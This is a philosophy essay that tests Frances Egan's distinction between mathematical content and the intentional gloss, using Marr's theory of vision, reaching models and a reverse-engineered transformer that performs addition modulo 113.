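# Frances Egan's account of mathematical and cognitive content, tested on reverse-engineered neural networks

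## Representation, computation and neural network circuits

Frances Egan is a philosopher of mind who works on computational theories, which explain a capacity such as seeing or reaching by describing it as the computation of some function. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, argues that such a theory explains the capacity once it gives the mathematical function, an algorithm for computing it, the physical states that carry out the computation, and some general facts about the normal environment. Claims about what the internal states represent in the world, such as an edge or a shadow, belong to a commentary that accompanies the theory. Egan calls this commentary the intentional gloss, using "intentional" in the philosophical sense of being about something. Small artificial neural networks are a good test of this view because researchers have worked out almost the whole algorithm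 of a few of them.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one such network to do addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112, where a sum that passes 112 starts again from 0, so 100 plus 50 comes to 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, and after about 10,000 passes through that data it also gave the right answer for nearly all the others. They then worked out the network's method from its internal numbers and wrote it out in a few lines of trigonometry. The network turns each input into an angle and adds the angles. In their account, certain internal quantities "represent" the cosine of an angle, and the middle layers produce "a representation of" the sum.

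A reader could delete the word "represent" everywhere and still predict the output for any pair of hours from the trigonometry and the network's internal numbers. But describing the network as adding already assumes some representation. The machine that runs it contains only electrical states, and to call what it does addition is to take some of those states as standing for 100, 50 and 37. Egan accepts that computational states have mathematical content. On her account, the gloss contains only what she calls cognitive content, which is content about the world. She developed the account on theories of human vision and reaching, and whether it fits a trained network is a separate question.

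### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a road map, the vehicle is the ink, and the content is the way the map presents the roads as being. The ink has physical properties such as width and colour, and it helps cause a driver to turn left by reflecting light into the driver's eye. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends this distinction to AI researchers and also uses the example of a map. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* defines the terms more exactly. A vehicle is a physically realized state or structure that bears content, and whatever a representation causes, it causes through its vehicle. A state has content if it has a "satisfaction condition", a condition under which it represents accurately. A map can become inaccurate without any change to its ink, for example when a flood carries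 away a bridge that it shows.

One content can have many vehicles. In *Vision*, his computational theory of sight, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) points out that thirty-seven is written 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Arabic numerals make it easy to spot a power of ten and hard to spot a power of two, binary numerals do the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. The same vehicle can also have different contents. Read as a decimal, 100101 is one hundred thousand one hundred and one, and the marks alone don't determine which reading applies.

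Egan's stock example is an adding machine, in which the vehicles are numerals and the contents are numbers. Putting the machine into the state for 2 and then the state for 3 causes it to enter the state for 5. The causal relations hold only among the vehicles, so it can seem puzzling that content explains anything the machine does.

### Essential, narrow and wide content

A state has its content essentially if it would be a different type of state with different content or none. As Egan notes, this makes sense only relative to some way of sorting states into types. An example from Egan's (1991) *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* illustrates this, though she uses it for a slightly different purpose. A company builds two physically identical answering machines. One is sold to the singles market and greets callers with "I love you", while the other goes to the Isle of View Hotel and greets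 them with the hotel's name, which sounds the same. A physicist, who doesn't sort by meaning, counts the machines as one type. A linguist counts two messages, because meaning is essential to a message under the linguist's way of sorting.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that cognitive science is about intentional states as such, which Egan takes to mean that it classifies mental states by their content. Egan holds the opposite view. She writes in the *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her book, that a mental state of the same kind might have had different content, or none.

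Whether content depends on a thinker's surroundings is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that an individual's intrinsic properties completely determine, so that any exact duplicate of the individual must share it. Wide (or broad) content also depends on the environment. The standard argument that ordinary content is wide comes from Hilary Putnam. His thought experiment is set in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, and involves a distant planet exactly like Earth except that its lakes hold a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Oscar on Earth and his double on the other planet are alike inside, yet Oscar's word "water" and the thoughts he expresses with it refer to H2O, while his double's refer to XYZ. Tyler Burge made a parallel argument about the social environment, that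 what a patient believes when he believes he has arthritis depends partly on how his community uses the word "arthritis".

Egan applies the thought experiment to an imaginary visual mechanism, Visua. On Earth, Visua's states vary with the edges of objects. On a planet where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate vary with shadows instead, and still help the organism to see. A theorist will naturally assign the content *edge* on Earth and *shadow* on the other planet, and both contents are wide. A more general content, "edgedow", could cover both, but it would still not be narrow, since the states of another duplicate on some third planet might vary with neither.

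Duplicates of a neural network need not be imagined, because software can be copied. For example, anyone can copy the file containing the trained 113-hour adder and use the copy to rotate 113 employees through the night shift. If the original's states represent hours and the copy's states represent employees, these contents are wide, meaning that they depend on factors outside the network. On Egan's account, mathematical content stays the same when the use changes in this way.

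### Marr's three levels and the dispute over vision

Marr divided a computational theory into function, algorithm and physical states, and explained the division with a supermarket cash register. The top level concerns what the device does and why. The register adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr says that these conditions define addition, but addition on a 113-hour clock also meets all four, even though it would make a basket totalling exactly 113 free. The further expectation that more goods cost more money rules out clock addition.

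The middle level consists of a representation for the inputs and outputs and an algorithm for turning one into the other, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical realization. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm that the till carries out with wires and transistors. Marr stresses that the levels constrain each other only loosely, so many algorithms can compute the same function and many machines can run the same algorithm. For the network, the function is addition modulo 113, the algorithm is the adding of angles, and the realization is a set of trained numerical settings on a chip. There is little to say about why the network computes this function, beyond the fact that the researchers picked the task and trained the network to do it. Marr reserves "computational theory" for the top level,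 whereas Egan uses the phrase for all three together.

Marr's theory of vision became the test case in a dispute over individualism, the thesis that psychology classifies mental states without regard to the subject's surroundings. Burge argued that the theory violates this thesis because Marr describes visual states as representing things, and what they represent depends on what normally causes them. In a different world, the same eye and brain would therefore be in states with different contents, and a theory that classifies states by content would have to classify them differently. Gabriel Segal denied that the contents in Marr's theory depend on normal causes and proposed narrow contents that physical duplicates share. Egan objected that Burge had treated everything in Marr's exposition as part of the theory, including the intentional descriptions that make it intelligible. She argued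 that a person moved to a world with different optics would go on computing the same functions by the same algorithms with the same neurons. Egan was inclined to conclude that the theory is not intentional at all, but she claimed to have shown only that Burge could not assume that it is. Burge maintained his position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a book-length defence of it from 2010.

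Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, then separated two issues that both sides had tended to conflate: how a theory sorts states and what fixes their contents. She argued that computational theories sort states by what goes on inside the system, while the contents that theorists assign to those states are typically wide. Both claims can be true, provided that the states do not have their contents essentially. To support the first claim, she borrowed a case from Martin Davies in which a component of the visual system, the "visex", is physically identical to a component of some creature's auditory system, the "audex". Swapping them would change neither creature's behaviour, and Egan inferred that they are one computational mechanism with two uses. Her inference depends on her stated premise that computational theories aim to characterize mechanisms. Someone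 who thinks they aim to explain how an organism copes with its surroundings could accept that the swap leaves behaviour unchanged and still sort the two components differently.

### The parts of a transformer

Marr wanted vision scientists to start with the problem and only later look at neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start from nearly the reverse position, since they can read every number in a network's realization but don't know the algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes the field's aim as finding out how a model computes its output, rather than cataloguing which outputs it gives. Researchers often give the answer as a circuit, a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a particular computation. Their answers for large models are often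 incomplete, but they can explain an unusually large part of the 113-hour adder.

The adder is a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Transformers take in and give out tokens, which in a chatbot are words or pieces of words. The adder's input is a row of three tokens: two numbers and an equals sign. Each number comes in as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a single 1 whose position identifies the number. This format puts 36 no closer to 37 than to any other number, so any arithmetical order inside the network has to come from training.

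The embedding is a table that replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has 128 entries in the network Nanda and colleagues studied. Later components read these vectors and add their own results to them. Attention moves information between positions in the row. At the equals sign, each of four attention heads computes how much weight to give every position and brings over a weighted mixture of the information there, so information about both numbers reaches that position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. It turns the vector into 512 new values, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the results into a vector again. A final table converts this into logits, one score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest score is the network's answer.

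Training fixes the entries in all these tables, which are the network's weights. The values the network computes on a given input are its activations, which change from one sum to the next. The 512 values in the MLP layer can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that activation space specifies how to combine the 512 values into one number, which measures how far along the direction the point lies. Researchers look at directions because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. Nanda and colleagues found directions in the adder along which this number closely follows the cosine of an angle proportional to the sum of the two inputs, and they say these directions "represent" the cosine.

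Later parts of the network might still not use a state that matches this closely. Researchers test this by deleting an activation, shifting it along some direction, or overwriting it with a value recorded on another input, and then checking the output. For example, if they write the internal state for 100 plus 50 modulo 113 into a run on two other numbers and the answer changes to 37, the network was using that state.

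### Two senses of "feature"

Interpretability researchers seldom speak of vehicles. They usually say "feature", and use it for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding papers of the field. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues imagined a neuron that fires only in the presence of a feature "such as the color red", which is a property of the picture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the ambiguity obscures two different lines of research, one into what a model represents and one into which parts of the model represent it.

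They find that "representation" is used loosely too. In machine learning it can refer to any intermediate pattern of activation, whereas philosophers mean an internal component whose function is to encode something external to the system. In the loose sense, the claim that the adder represents numbers means little more than that it has inner states. The claim is much stronger in the philosophers' sense, and it is not obvious that the cosine of an angle is the kind of external thing their definition requires.

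Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, which is the representational vehicle. But they define it as the feature *of* some concept, and the structure must both predict and causally affect that concept's presence or expression. A direction exists in the space whatever anyone calls it, but it counts as a feature under this definition only together with a content. Features, when classified as features, therefore have their contents essentially.

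## Mathematical content and what belongs to a computational theory

Egan links computational states to contents, much as Barez and colleagues link features to concepts, but her contents are mathematical. A function takes arguments and returns values, as addition takes the arguments 2 and 3 and returns the value 5. On Egan's account, a computing device's inputs represent a function's arguments and its outputs represent the function's values. She calls these arguments and values, which can be numbers, vectors or other mathematical objects, the device's mathematical contents.

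### What makes a device an adder

Egan uses a mapping from types of physical state to numbers to explain what it is for a physical system to add. Suppose the mapping takes state p1 to the number n, state p2 to m, and state p3 to n + m. The system adds if going into p1 and then p2 causes it to go into p3, and if its other causal steps match sums in the same way. No calculator does this for every number, because its display has a limited number of digits. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, accepts that describing a calculator as adding idealizes it, but still takes the description to be literally true.

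If any mapping from physical states to numbers were enough, adding machines would be everywhere. Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) gives the example of a wall. Someone could assign numbers to its successive states so that they come out as sums, but that person would have to do the sums first, and the wall would contribute nothing. Egan therefore requires the mapping to be fairly direct, though she admits that this requirement needs a more precise statement. She also distinguishes computing a function from merely behaving in a way that the function describes. The planets, for example, move as Kepler's laws describe without computing those laws. Theorists attribute a computation to a system to explain how it performs a cognitive task, and the solar system doesn't perform one.

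In her 2020 paper, Egan divides the mapping into two steps. A realization function groups physical states into vehicles, and an interpretation function maps the vehicles to numbers. For example, the chip in a calculator might treat any voltage above 2 volts as high and any voltage below 0.8 volts as low. The exact voltages differ slightly each time someone types a 2, but the realization function groups them all into one pattern of highs and lows. The interpretation function maps that pattern to the number 2. Egan compares the grouping to the way biologists pick out genes by what they do in producing proteins, ignoring some of their chemistry. She thinks the vehicles in a well-confirmed theory are as real as genes.

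The mapping to numbers lets us say that the calculator has made a mistake. If someone drops it in water, typing 2 and 3 may put it in the state mapped to 6, and it then misrepresents the sum.

Vehicles can also be spread over a whole network. One of Egan's examples is the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's model of how the brain holds the eyes still. People can keep their gaze fixed for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must store the eyes' position without visual input. In Seung's model, a network in the brainstem receives pulses that carry the velocity of each eye movement and integrates them, adding them to a running total. After each pulse, the network settles into a new stable state. Only the state of the whole network encodes where the eyes point. The directions in the 113-hour adder are spread out in a similar way.

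Egan uses Seung's model to argue against philosophers who hold that a model explains a capacity only if its variables correspond to components of the mechanism. The variable for eye position does not correspond to any component, yet the model seems to explain how the eyes stay still. Her opponents could reply that the model explains this only because researchers also know how the units interact. Egan agrees that a complete explanation includes those details, but denies that the mathematical description gets its explanatory force from them.

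### Marr's filter

Egan developed her account on theories of the brain, where the functions are less familiar than addition. Her main example from vision is a filter in Marr's theory that works on the pattern of light at the back of the eye. The filter computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. If I(x, y) is the light intensity at each point of the image, its output is

∇²(G ∗ I), where ∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y².

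G is the Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights. Combining it with I replaces each intensity with a weighted average of the intensities around it, which blurs the image slightly and removes noise. The Laplacian, ∇², then measures how the rate of change in intensity is itself changing.

In one dimension, the Laplacian at a point is roughly the sum of its two neighbours' intensities minus twice its own. If we leave out the blurring, a row of six points with intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50 gives 0, 40, −40 and 0 at the four inner points. The sign changes between the third and fourth points of the row, where the brightness jumps. Marr calls such a place a zero-crossing, and he based his account of how people detect edges on zero-crossings.

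The calculation does not involve the concepts of edges or objects. We can describe what the filter does informally in many ways, but Egan points out that Marr treats the mathematical description as the important one. On her view, this description determines what type of device the filter is. She calls it a function-theoretic characterization because it identifies a device by the mathematical function it computes.

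### Reaching for a cup

Egan's other main example is a theory of reaching that Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise published in 2005. They divide the task of moving a hand to a target into three computations, which Egan writes as follows:

1. f(θ) = X_ee gives the position of the hand from the angles of the joints and other bodily information.
2. X_t − X_ee = X_dv subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target to give a difference vector.
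3. f(X_dv) = Δθ turns the difference vector into the changes of joint angle that will move the hand. (The f here is a different function from the one in the first line.)

For example, suppose that an arm moves flat over a table and that the upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimetres long. Positions here are in centimetres from the shoulder, although the theory uses coordinates centred on the eyes. If the upper arm points along the first axis and the elbow bends at a right angle, the hand is at (30, 30). A cup stands at (30, 40), so the difference vector is (0, 10). To reach the cup, the shoulder must turn by about 20 degrees and the elbow straighten by about 23. The same movement of the hand from another starting posture would require different turns, so the third function must also depend on the current joint angles, which the short formula leaves out.

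Shadmehr and Wise assign the three computations to networks in three areas of the cortex. The brain repeats them as the hand moves, to reduce the difference vector to zero. Egan is most interested in the subtraction, because people also use it for other things. A sailor who knows the vectors from the home port to the ship and to a buried treasure can subtract the first from the second to find the course from the ship to the treasure.

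Egan thinks such descriptions explain so much because mathematicians understood the functions before anyone applied them to the brain. A theorist who recognizes that a network is subtracting vectors can make sense of an apparently mixed collection of inputs and outputs, already knows several algorithms the network might be using, and can predict what it will do with untried inputs.

Some brain mechanisms may compute functions that have no familiar name. Egan mentions Mitchell Marcus's 1980 model of how people work out the grammar of a sentence. Marcus extended a standard method from computer science to fit the facts about human language, until the result could be described only in terms of that task. Such a description can still predict what people will do, but it lacks the advantage of the sailor's subtraction, which people already understood from other uses.

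### Other surroundings and other senses

Egan calls function-theoretic descriptions environment-neutral because they leave out the surroundings in which a device normally works. Marr's filter would compute the same function on a planet where light behaved differently, or in a brain kept alive in a vat. She also calls the descriptions domain-general because they leave out what the device is for. The filter could serve hearing as well as sight, and Egan finds it plausible that each of the senses has a filter of this kind. The intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50 could just as well give the loudness of a sound at six successive moments, and the change of sign would then mark a sudden rise in loudness, such as a door slamming.

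Egan argues that the mathematical function a device computes does not depend on its surroundings. Part of the visual system, for example, works out how far away things are by comparing the images in the two eyes. If light travelled along bent paths, the result would no longer be the distance. On Egan's account, the device would still produce the same mathematical output, but that output would correspond to a different physical quantity. A device that gives the value 40 in both worlds has computed the same function in both, even if an object is 40 centimetres away in only one of them.

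This makes mathematical content look like narrow content, the kind that any exact duplicate of an individual must share. Egan's 1999 paper comes close to saying so. She holds that physical duplicates are also computational duplicates, and she grants in a footnote that describing a device by its mathematical function is a semantic description. But she also argues there that computational psychology doesn't need narrow content. Fodor and others had reasoned that computational states depend only on what is inside the subject and have their contents essentially, so their contents must also depend only on what is inside. Egan denies that the states have their contents essentially, and here she means contents such as depth or edges.

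Those philosophers wanted to capture what Oscar and his double on the other planet have in common when they think about what each calls "water". Mathematical content wouldn't have captured this. When the two men reach for a glass, their brains may compute the same difference vector, but that vector has nothing to do with what is in the glass.

Mathematical content may not be strictly narrow. A calculator's states stand for the same numbers on any planet, as long as the theorist keeps the same interpretation function. But Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that one device can support several interpretation functions, and that facts outside the device help determine which one explains its behaviour. If he is right, physical duplicates in different environments could differ in mathematical content.

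### The parts of the theory proper

The function alone doesn't explain how anyone sees or reaches, and Egan doesn't claim that it does. Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, lists five parts of what she calls the computational theory proper:

1. the mathematical function that the device computes;
2. the algorithms that it uses to compute the function;
3. the structures that the algorithms maintain;
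4. the computational processes that operate on those structures;
5. general facts about the normal environment, which she calls the ecological component.

In the summary of her 2025 book, Egan adds that a complete account will also specify how neural matter realizes the structures and processes.

In Marr's theory of edges, the function is the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The algorithm blurs the image by different amounts, applies the Laplacian and looks for zero-crossings. The structures include the zero-crossings and a structure Marr calls EDGE. The processes build an EDGE where zero-crossings coincide at several degrees of blurring. These four parts are enough to predict what the device will do in any environment, including one where it is useless.

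They aren't enough to explain why the device helps anyone see. For that, Egan needs the ecological component, the facts about the normal environment that explain why computing this function there is enough to accomplish the task. For Marr's filter, the relevant fact is that sharp changes of intensity that coincide at several scales usually come from something physical in the scene, such as an object's boundary or a change in illumination.

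Shimon Ullman's 1979 theory of how people see the shapes of moving objects shows how much can depend on this component. Ullman proposed that the visual system takes three views of four points that don't lie in one plane, and computes the only rigid arrangement of the points that fits all three views. The method gives the true shape of a chair because chairs, like most objects, keep their shape when they move. In a world of jellyfish, which change shape as they move, the same mechanism would compute the same function but seldom find the true shape. Egan notes that scientists know very little about how neurons carry out Ullman's computation, so the fact that most objects are rigid contributes more to the explanation than any fact about the brain.

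The theory proper includes the ecological component, so only its other parts are environment-neutral. The facts it includes about the environment are correlations, for example that an EDGE normally occurs when there is a boundary in the scene. Egan regards the statement that an EDGE represents a boundary as shorthand for such correlations, and she places that statement in the gloss.

A reader of Egan's book summary objected that a theorist can't pick out the relevant correlations without already having some idea of what the states are tracking. Egan replied that the theorist starts from a capacity such as catching flies, looks for environmental properties that correlate with success, and tests hypotheses about which of them the internal states track. She agreed that the capacity is described in intentional terms but denied that this makes the explanation intentional. She also granted that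 relevance is partly pragmatic. A frog's internal state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things, and which correlation matters depends on what the theorist wants to explain. The theorist's interests therefore partly determine which facts go into the ecological component, though the facts don't depend on anyone's interests.

### How the view developed

Egan's early papers contain most of these ideas but give content a larger role. *Computation and content* (1995) was the last of three papers that Egan cited in 1999 for her claim that computational theories sort states without regard to what they represent. But according to *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Egan also argues at length in the 1995 paper that broad content plays a major role in theories of cognition.

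In 1992, Egan compared the role of contents in psychology to that of models in physics, and in the 1999 paper she spelled out the comparison. Contents can make a formal theory easier to follow, and they can stand in for details that the theorist hasn't worked out yet. But she also gave them a role with no counterpart in physics. Researchers ask how the visual system detects depth, and a purely formal theory can't answer a question put in those terms. She concluded that attributing content is "necessary to explain" how a formal process amounts to seeing.

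In *Computational models*, Egan (2010) describes representational content as a gloss on the computational account. By 2014 she no longer held that the explanation needs such content. Her paper from that year includes general facts about the environment, the ecological component, in the theory proper and says that these facts and the function-theoretic description are together strictly speaking sufficient to explain the organism's success. The ecological component therefore has the explanatory role that only content could have in her 1999 account. The gloss still connects the theory to the question researchers began with, but they could in principle do without it.

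In 1999 Egan called computation "non-semantic" and mentioned its mathematical meaning only in the footnote. In the 2014 paper she treated mathematical content as one of two kinds of content and made it part of the computational theory. She gave the ecological component its name in the 2018 chapter, and in the 2020 paper she combined realism about vehicles with a pragmatic account of content. *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the approach to everyday talk of beliefs and to perceptual experience.

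### Do the structures really represent vectors?

Egan's remarks about mathematical content are hard to fit together. In the 2014 paper, she writes that the structures in a computational theory "have their mathematical contents essentially". A few pages later, she writes that even this content "has a pragmatic rationale", since it reflects theorists' commitment to describing mechanisms using general functions they already understand.

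These two remarks may be compatible, because whether a state has its content essentially depends on how theorists sort states. If they sort devices by the functions they compute, a device that computed a different function would belong to a different type. The theorists may still have practical reasons for sorting this way.

Her later statements are harder to reconcile. In lecture slides, Egan (2018) says that a computational theory takes states to "literally represent" the arguments and values of a function, and that "we should be straightforwardly realist" about these contents. In the January 2026 summary of her book, she writes of the vectors in the theory of reaching that there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent" them. She justifies the description by its success in capturing the causal organization behind the capacity, and says that the talk of representing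 simply follows from it.

In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan defends a similar position against the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, who denies that computational models are literally true of brains. She insists that the brain literally computes, because the function picks out a real property of the brain, its causal organization. But she calls the claim that the brain's states represent arguments and values a "trivial consequence" of describing it this way. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff answers that the models are too idealized to support realism even about mathematical content.

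Orlandi's (2026) review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes how the book compares the use of numbers in theories of the brain to measurement. When someone says that a coin has a mass of seven grams, the number seven stands for the coin's mass on a scale. The coin contains no number, and nobody asks what connects it to the number seven. In the same way, theorists can use numbers to keep track of brain states without supposing that the brain has some special relation to numbers. Orlandi asks whether "content" is then the right word, since all that remains is a mapping between a mathematical description and a physical system.

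If Egan accepts this reading, she weakens one of her own arguments. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that the "representations" in theories of vision don't represent anything. Egan replied in 2014 that he is wrong because, according to those theories, they represent mathematical objects. That reply is weaker if there is little point in asking whether they really do.

If she holds instead that the structures literally represent vectors, we can ask what makes this true. She rules out the usual answers herself, since vectors don't cause anything in the brain and evolution can't have selected a state for detecting them. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Marco Facchin argues that mathematical contents fail requirements that most philosophers place on theories of content. Egan could reply that a computational theory doesn't have to explain what ties a brain state to a vector, just as physics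 doesn't have to explain what ties a coin to the number seven. But then mathematical content is as pragmatic as the content *edge*, and she needs some other reason for putting mathematical content in the theory and *edge* in the gloss.

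## Why Egan treats cognitive content as a gloss

Egan does have another reason, and it concerns how a state comes to have a content such as *edge*. Theorists assign these cognitive contents with a particular task in mind, such as seeing or reaching. She develops the argument over several papers, and it comes to this:

1. No natural relation between a vehicle and the world picks out one content for that vehicle.
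2. Theorists settle on one content by considering which capacity they want to explain and what their readers will find salient and easy to follow.
3. The vehicle would keep its place in the theory if it had a different content, or none.
4. So cognitive content is not part of the theory proper.

A natural relation, in this debate, is one that philosophers can describe without using words such as "means" or "represents". Causation is an example.

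### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves across its field of view. In the wild this is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a BB, a metal pellet for an air gun. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap. Egan lists several things that this state could represent, including *fly*, *food*, *fly or BB* and *small dark moving thing*. When the frog swallows a pellet, the state has misrepresented it if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small dark moving things.

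Many philosophers have looked for a natural relation that would settle what a state represents, and Egan finds the same trouble with each proposal. Some say that a state represents what causes it, given certain conditions, which have to exclude pellets because they also cause the frog's state. Fred Dretske, for example, counted only what causes the state during a learning period. But a fly affects the frog's brain through a patch of light on the frog's retina, so the patch causes the state whenever the fly does, during learning and afterwards. A causal theory has to explain why the state represents the fly and not the patch.

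Ruth Millikan and others appeal to evolution, holding that the state represents flies if its natural function is to indicate flies. But the frog's ancestors survived by catching things that were at once flies, food and small dark moving things, and supporters of this approach have argued for each of the three as the state's content. Even if they agreed on flies, they would still face a doubt that Egan takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, which is that a detector of undetached fly parts, or of brief stages in a fly's life, would feed the frog just as well.

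Others say that states represent what they resemble in structure, as a map resembles a town. But if a map resembles a town, the town also resembles the map, and it does not represent the map. Structural resemblances are also easy to find. For example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with both the temperature of the room and the volume of the mercury.

Terence Horgan and George Graham suggest instead that conscious experience fixes the contents of all mental states, including unconscious ones. Egan objects that scientists don't assign contents in this way. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel credited the Tunisian desert ant with a representation of its own position after considering how it behaves in the desert and when it succeeds or fails. His theory does not depend on whether ants experience anything.

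None of this proves that no natural relation could determine content, and Egan calls herself agnostic about whether philosophers will find one that does. She suspects that a relation with enough conditions to get every case right would be too complicated for anyone to see why it should determine content. She also points out that scientists assign definite contents even though no theory of the relation is generally accepted, so they must be deciding what content to assign in some other way.

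A critic of the first premise has to identify a relation that determines a single content and explain why that relation matters. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, begins this task with the toad. A toad strikes at things that are longer than they are wide and move along their length, as a worm does. When one appears, certain cells in the toad's midbrain fire rapidly. A strip of cardboard moved lengthwise has the same effect, while a stunned cricket moved sideways normally does not. Neander concludes that the cells represent something worm-like, since vision has to pick up visible features before invisible ones such as food value. An ecologist can then use the concept of prey to explain the toad's diet, adding that worm-like things in its habitat are often edible, without supposing that the toad has that concept.

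Neander therefore denies that different explanatory aims lead to rival contents. Explaining a cognitive capacity requires a content, unlike explaining diet or survival. Explaining other cognitive capacities only adds detail to that content. For example, the same cells help the toad turn towards its target, so their content may also include a rough location. But a state can be right about what the target is and wrong about where it is.

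This is a good answer to Egan's use of the frog, but it does not show that a natural relation fixes the content, because Neander arrives at *worm-like* by preferring an approach that treats perception as extracting information from light. She allows that people who favour other approaches might choose *food*, and leaves open whether those approaches could explain the toad's capacities equally well.

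Orlandi rejects the argument from indeterminacy for a different reason. Even if nobody can specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on anyone's interests. Orlandi adds that some attributions of content are better than others. Egan agrees with this last point, noting that a theorist could justify saying that a system's states represent the Dow Jones share index only if the states went up and down with the market.

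But Orlandi's first point exposes a gap, because the frog's state might have a real content that is less precise than any of the English phrases on Egan's list. Egan holds that a state needs a definite content before it can misrepresent. An imprecise content would leave it unsettled whether the state misrepresents the pellet, but it would settle other cases. If the state occurs when nothing is moving in front of the frog, it misrepresents whether its content is flies, food or small dark moving things.

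### Edges, shadows and edgedows

On Egan's account, the content that theorists assign to a structure depends mostly on the capacity they want to explain. Theorists of vision consider only things that can affect the light reaching the eye, and theorists of reaching consider the positions of objects and the angles of joints. They then choose among the remaining candidates for convenience. Marr's structure EDGE occurs where there is a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or how much light a surface reflects. When the list of things that can cause a structure gets too long to be useful, the theorist may say instead that the structure represents something in the image, as Marr does with zero-crossings.

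The frog's state gets its content the same way. Egan expects a biologist who studies the frog's place in its environment to choose *fly*, one who studies its survival to choose *food*, and one who studies how it catches prey to choose *small dark moving thing*. Nobody chooses *fly stage*, because people don't ordinarily talk about stages of flies.

Egan illustrates the role of convenience with a story about Visua, the imaginary mechanism that tracks edges on Earth, and its duplicate Twin Visua, which tracks shadows on Twin Earth. The scientist who developed the theory of Visua has written a textbook about it, and an editor asks for an edition that will sell on both planets. The scientist can't write that the mechanism represents edges or that it represents shadows, because each claim would be false on one of the planets. The new edition therefore uses the broader label "edgedow".

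Sales on Earth fall sharply, because readers who want to know how an animal sees what is in front of it must now first read an appendix on how edgedows relate to edges. The editor gives up and commissions a separate commentary for each planet, to go with a single account of the mechanism.

The broader label is still wide, because a duplicate on a third planet might track something else again. A label broad enough for all three planets would face the same problem with a fourth. A content that covered every possible environment would be narrow, but it would not help readers understand how an animal sees on its own planet. Egan concludes that a science of the mind meant for every planet would probably not assign anything like ordinary content.

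The choice between *edge* and *edgedow* affects which states count as errors. In poor light, a shadow on Earth may put Visua into the state that an edge normally causes. This is a mistake if the state represents edges, but not if it represents edgedows. The example counts against a critic who might answer that both labels are correct on Earth and that *edge* is only more precise, as *dog* is more precise than *animal*.

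A better answer for the critic is that Visua's states on Earth normally vary with edges and not with shadows. This is a reason to prefer *edge* on Earth that has nothing to do with textbook sales. To refute the second premise, however, the critic would have to show that such facts always favour one candidate, so that the choice never depends on convenience. The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a view of this sort. He ties content to the correlations and structural correspondences that figure in certain causal explanations, and argues that content is then no more relative to human interests than the properties that other sciences study.

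### Changing the content and keeping the vehicle

Since the same account of the mechanism applies on both planets, Egan infers that the content can change while the vehicle stays the same. The content could also change if the same structures served hearing instead of sight, and a theorist might give them no content at all in surroundings where they were of no use. Even the name EDGE is optional, and Egan remarks that Marr could have called that structure "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17". Marr named two other structures, BLOB and BAR, after their shapes.

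Orlandi thinks that this begs the question. Orlandi holds that what matters is what a system's states represent, and are designed to represent, within that system. An aneroid barometer, which measures pressure with a small sealed metal box, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Someone who sorts instruments by their use will count the altimeter and the tyre gauge as two kinds of instrument with the same box inside. Someone who sorts mental states by their use will likewise deny that Visua and Twin Visua have states of the same kind.

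Egan's claim, however, is about how computational theories sort states, and she can support it by citing Marr's insistence on the mathematical description. Her critics need an example of a computational theory that separates two otherwise identical mechanisms because of what their states represent. Such an example would seriously weaken her position because, as Shagrir observes, if cognitive content helped to identify a computation, and cognitive content is a gloss, then the computation would be partly a gloss too.

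De Sá Pereira and Barcellos (2025) press a similar objection in *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation*. They follow Burge in holding that Oscar on Earth and his double, whose lakes contain XYZ, are in different mental states, not in one state with two contents. Egan's book says that *water* and *twater* (a word for XYZ) can pick out the same inner state in both men, just as 212 in Fahrenheit and 100 in Celsius pick out the same temperature. The reviewers reply that the comparison fails because the two numbers refer to one property, while the two words refer to different liquids.

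That reply is wrong about what Egan is comparing. The temperature corresponds to the men's inner state, and two labels can pick out the same inner state even if they mention different liquids. But her comparison will persuade only people who already agree that the two men are in the same state, and Burge doesn't.

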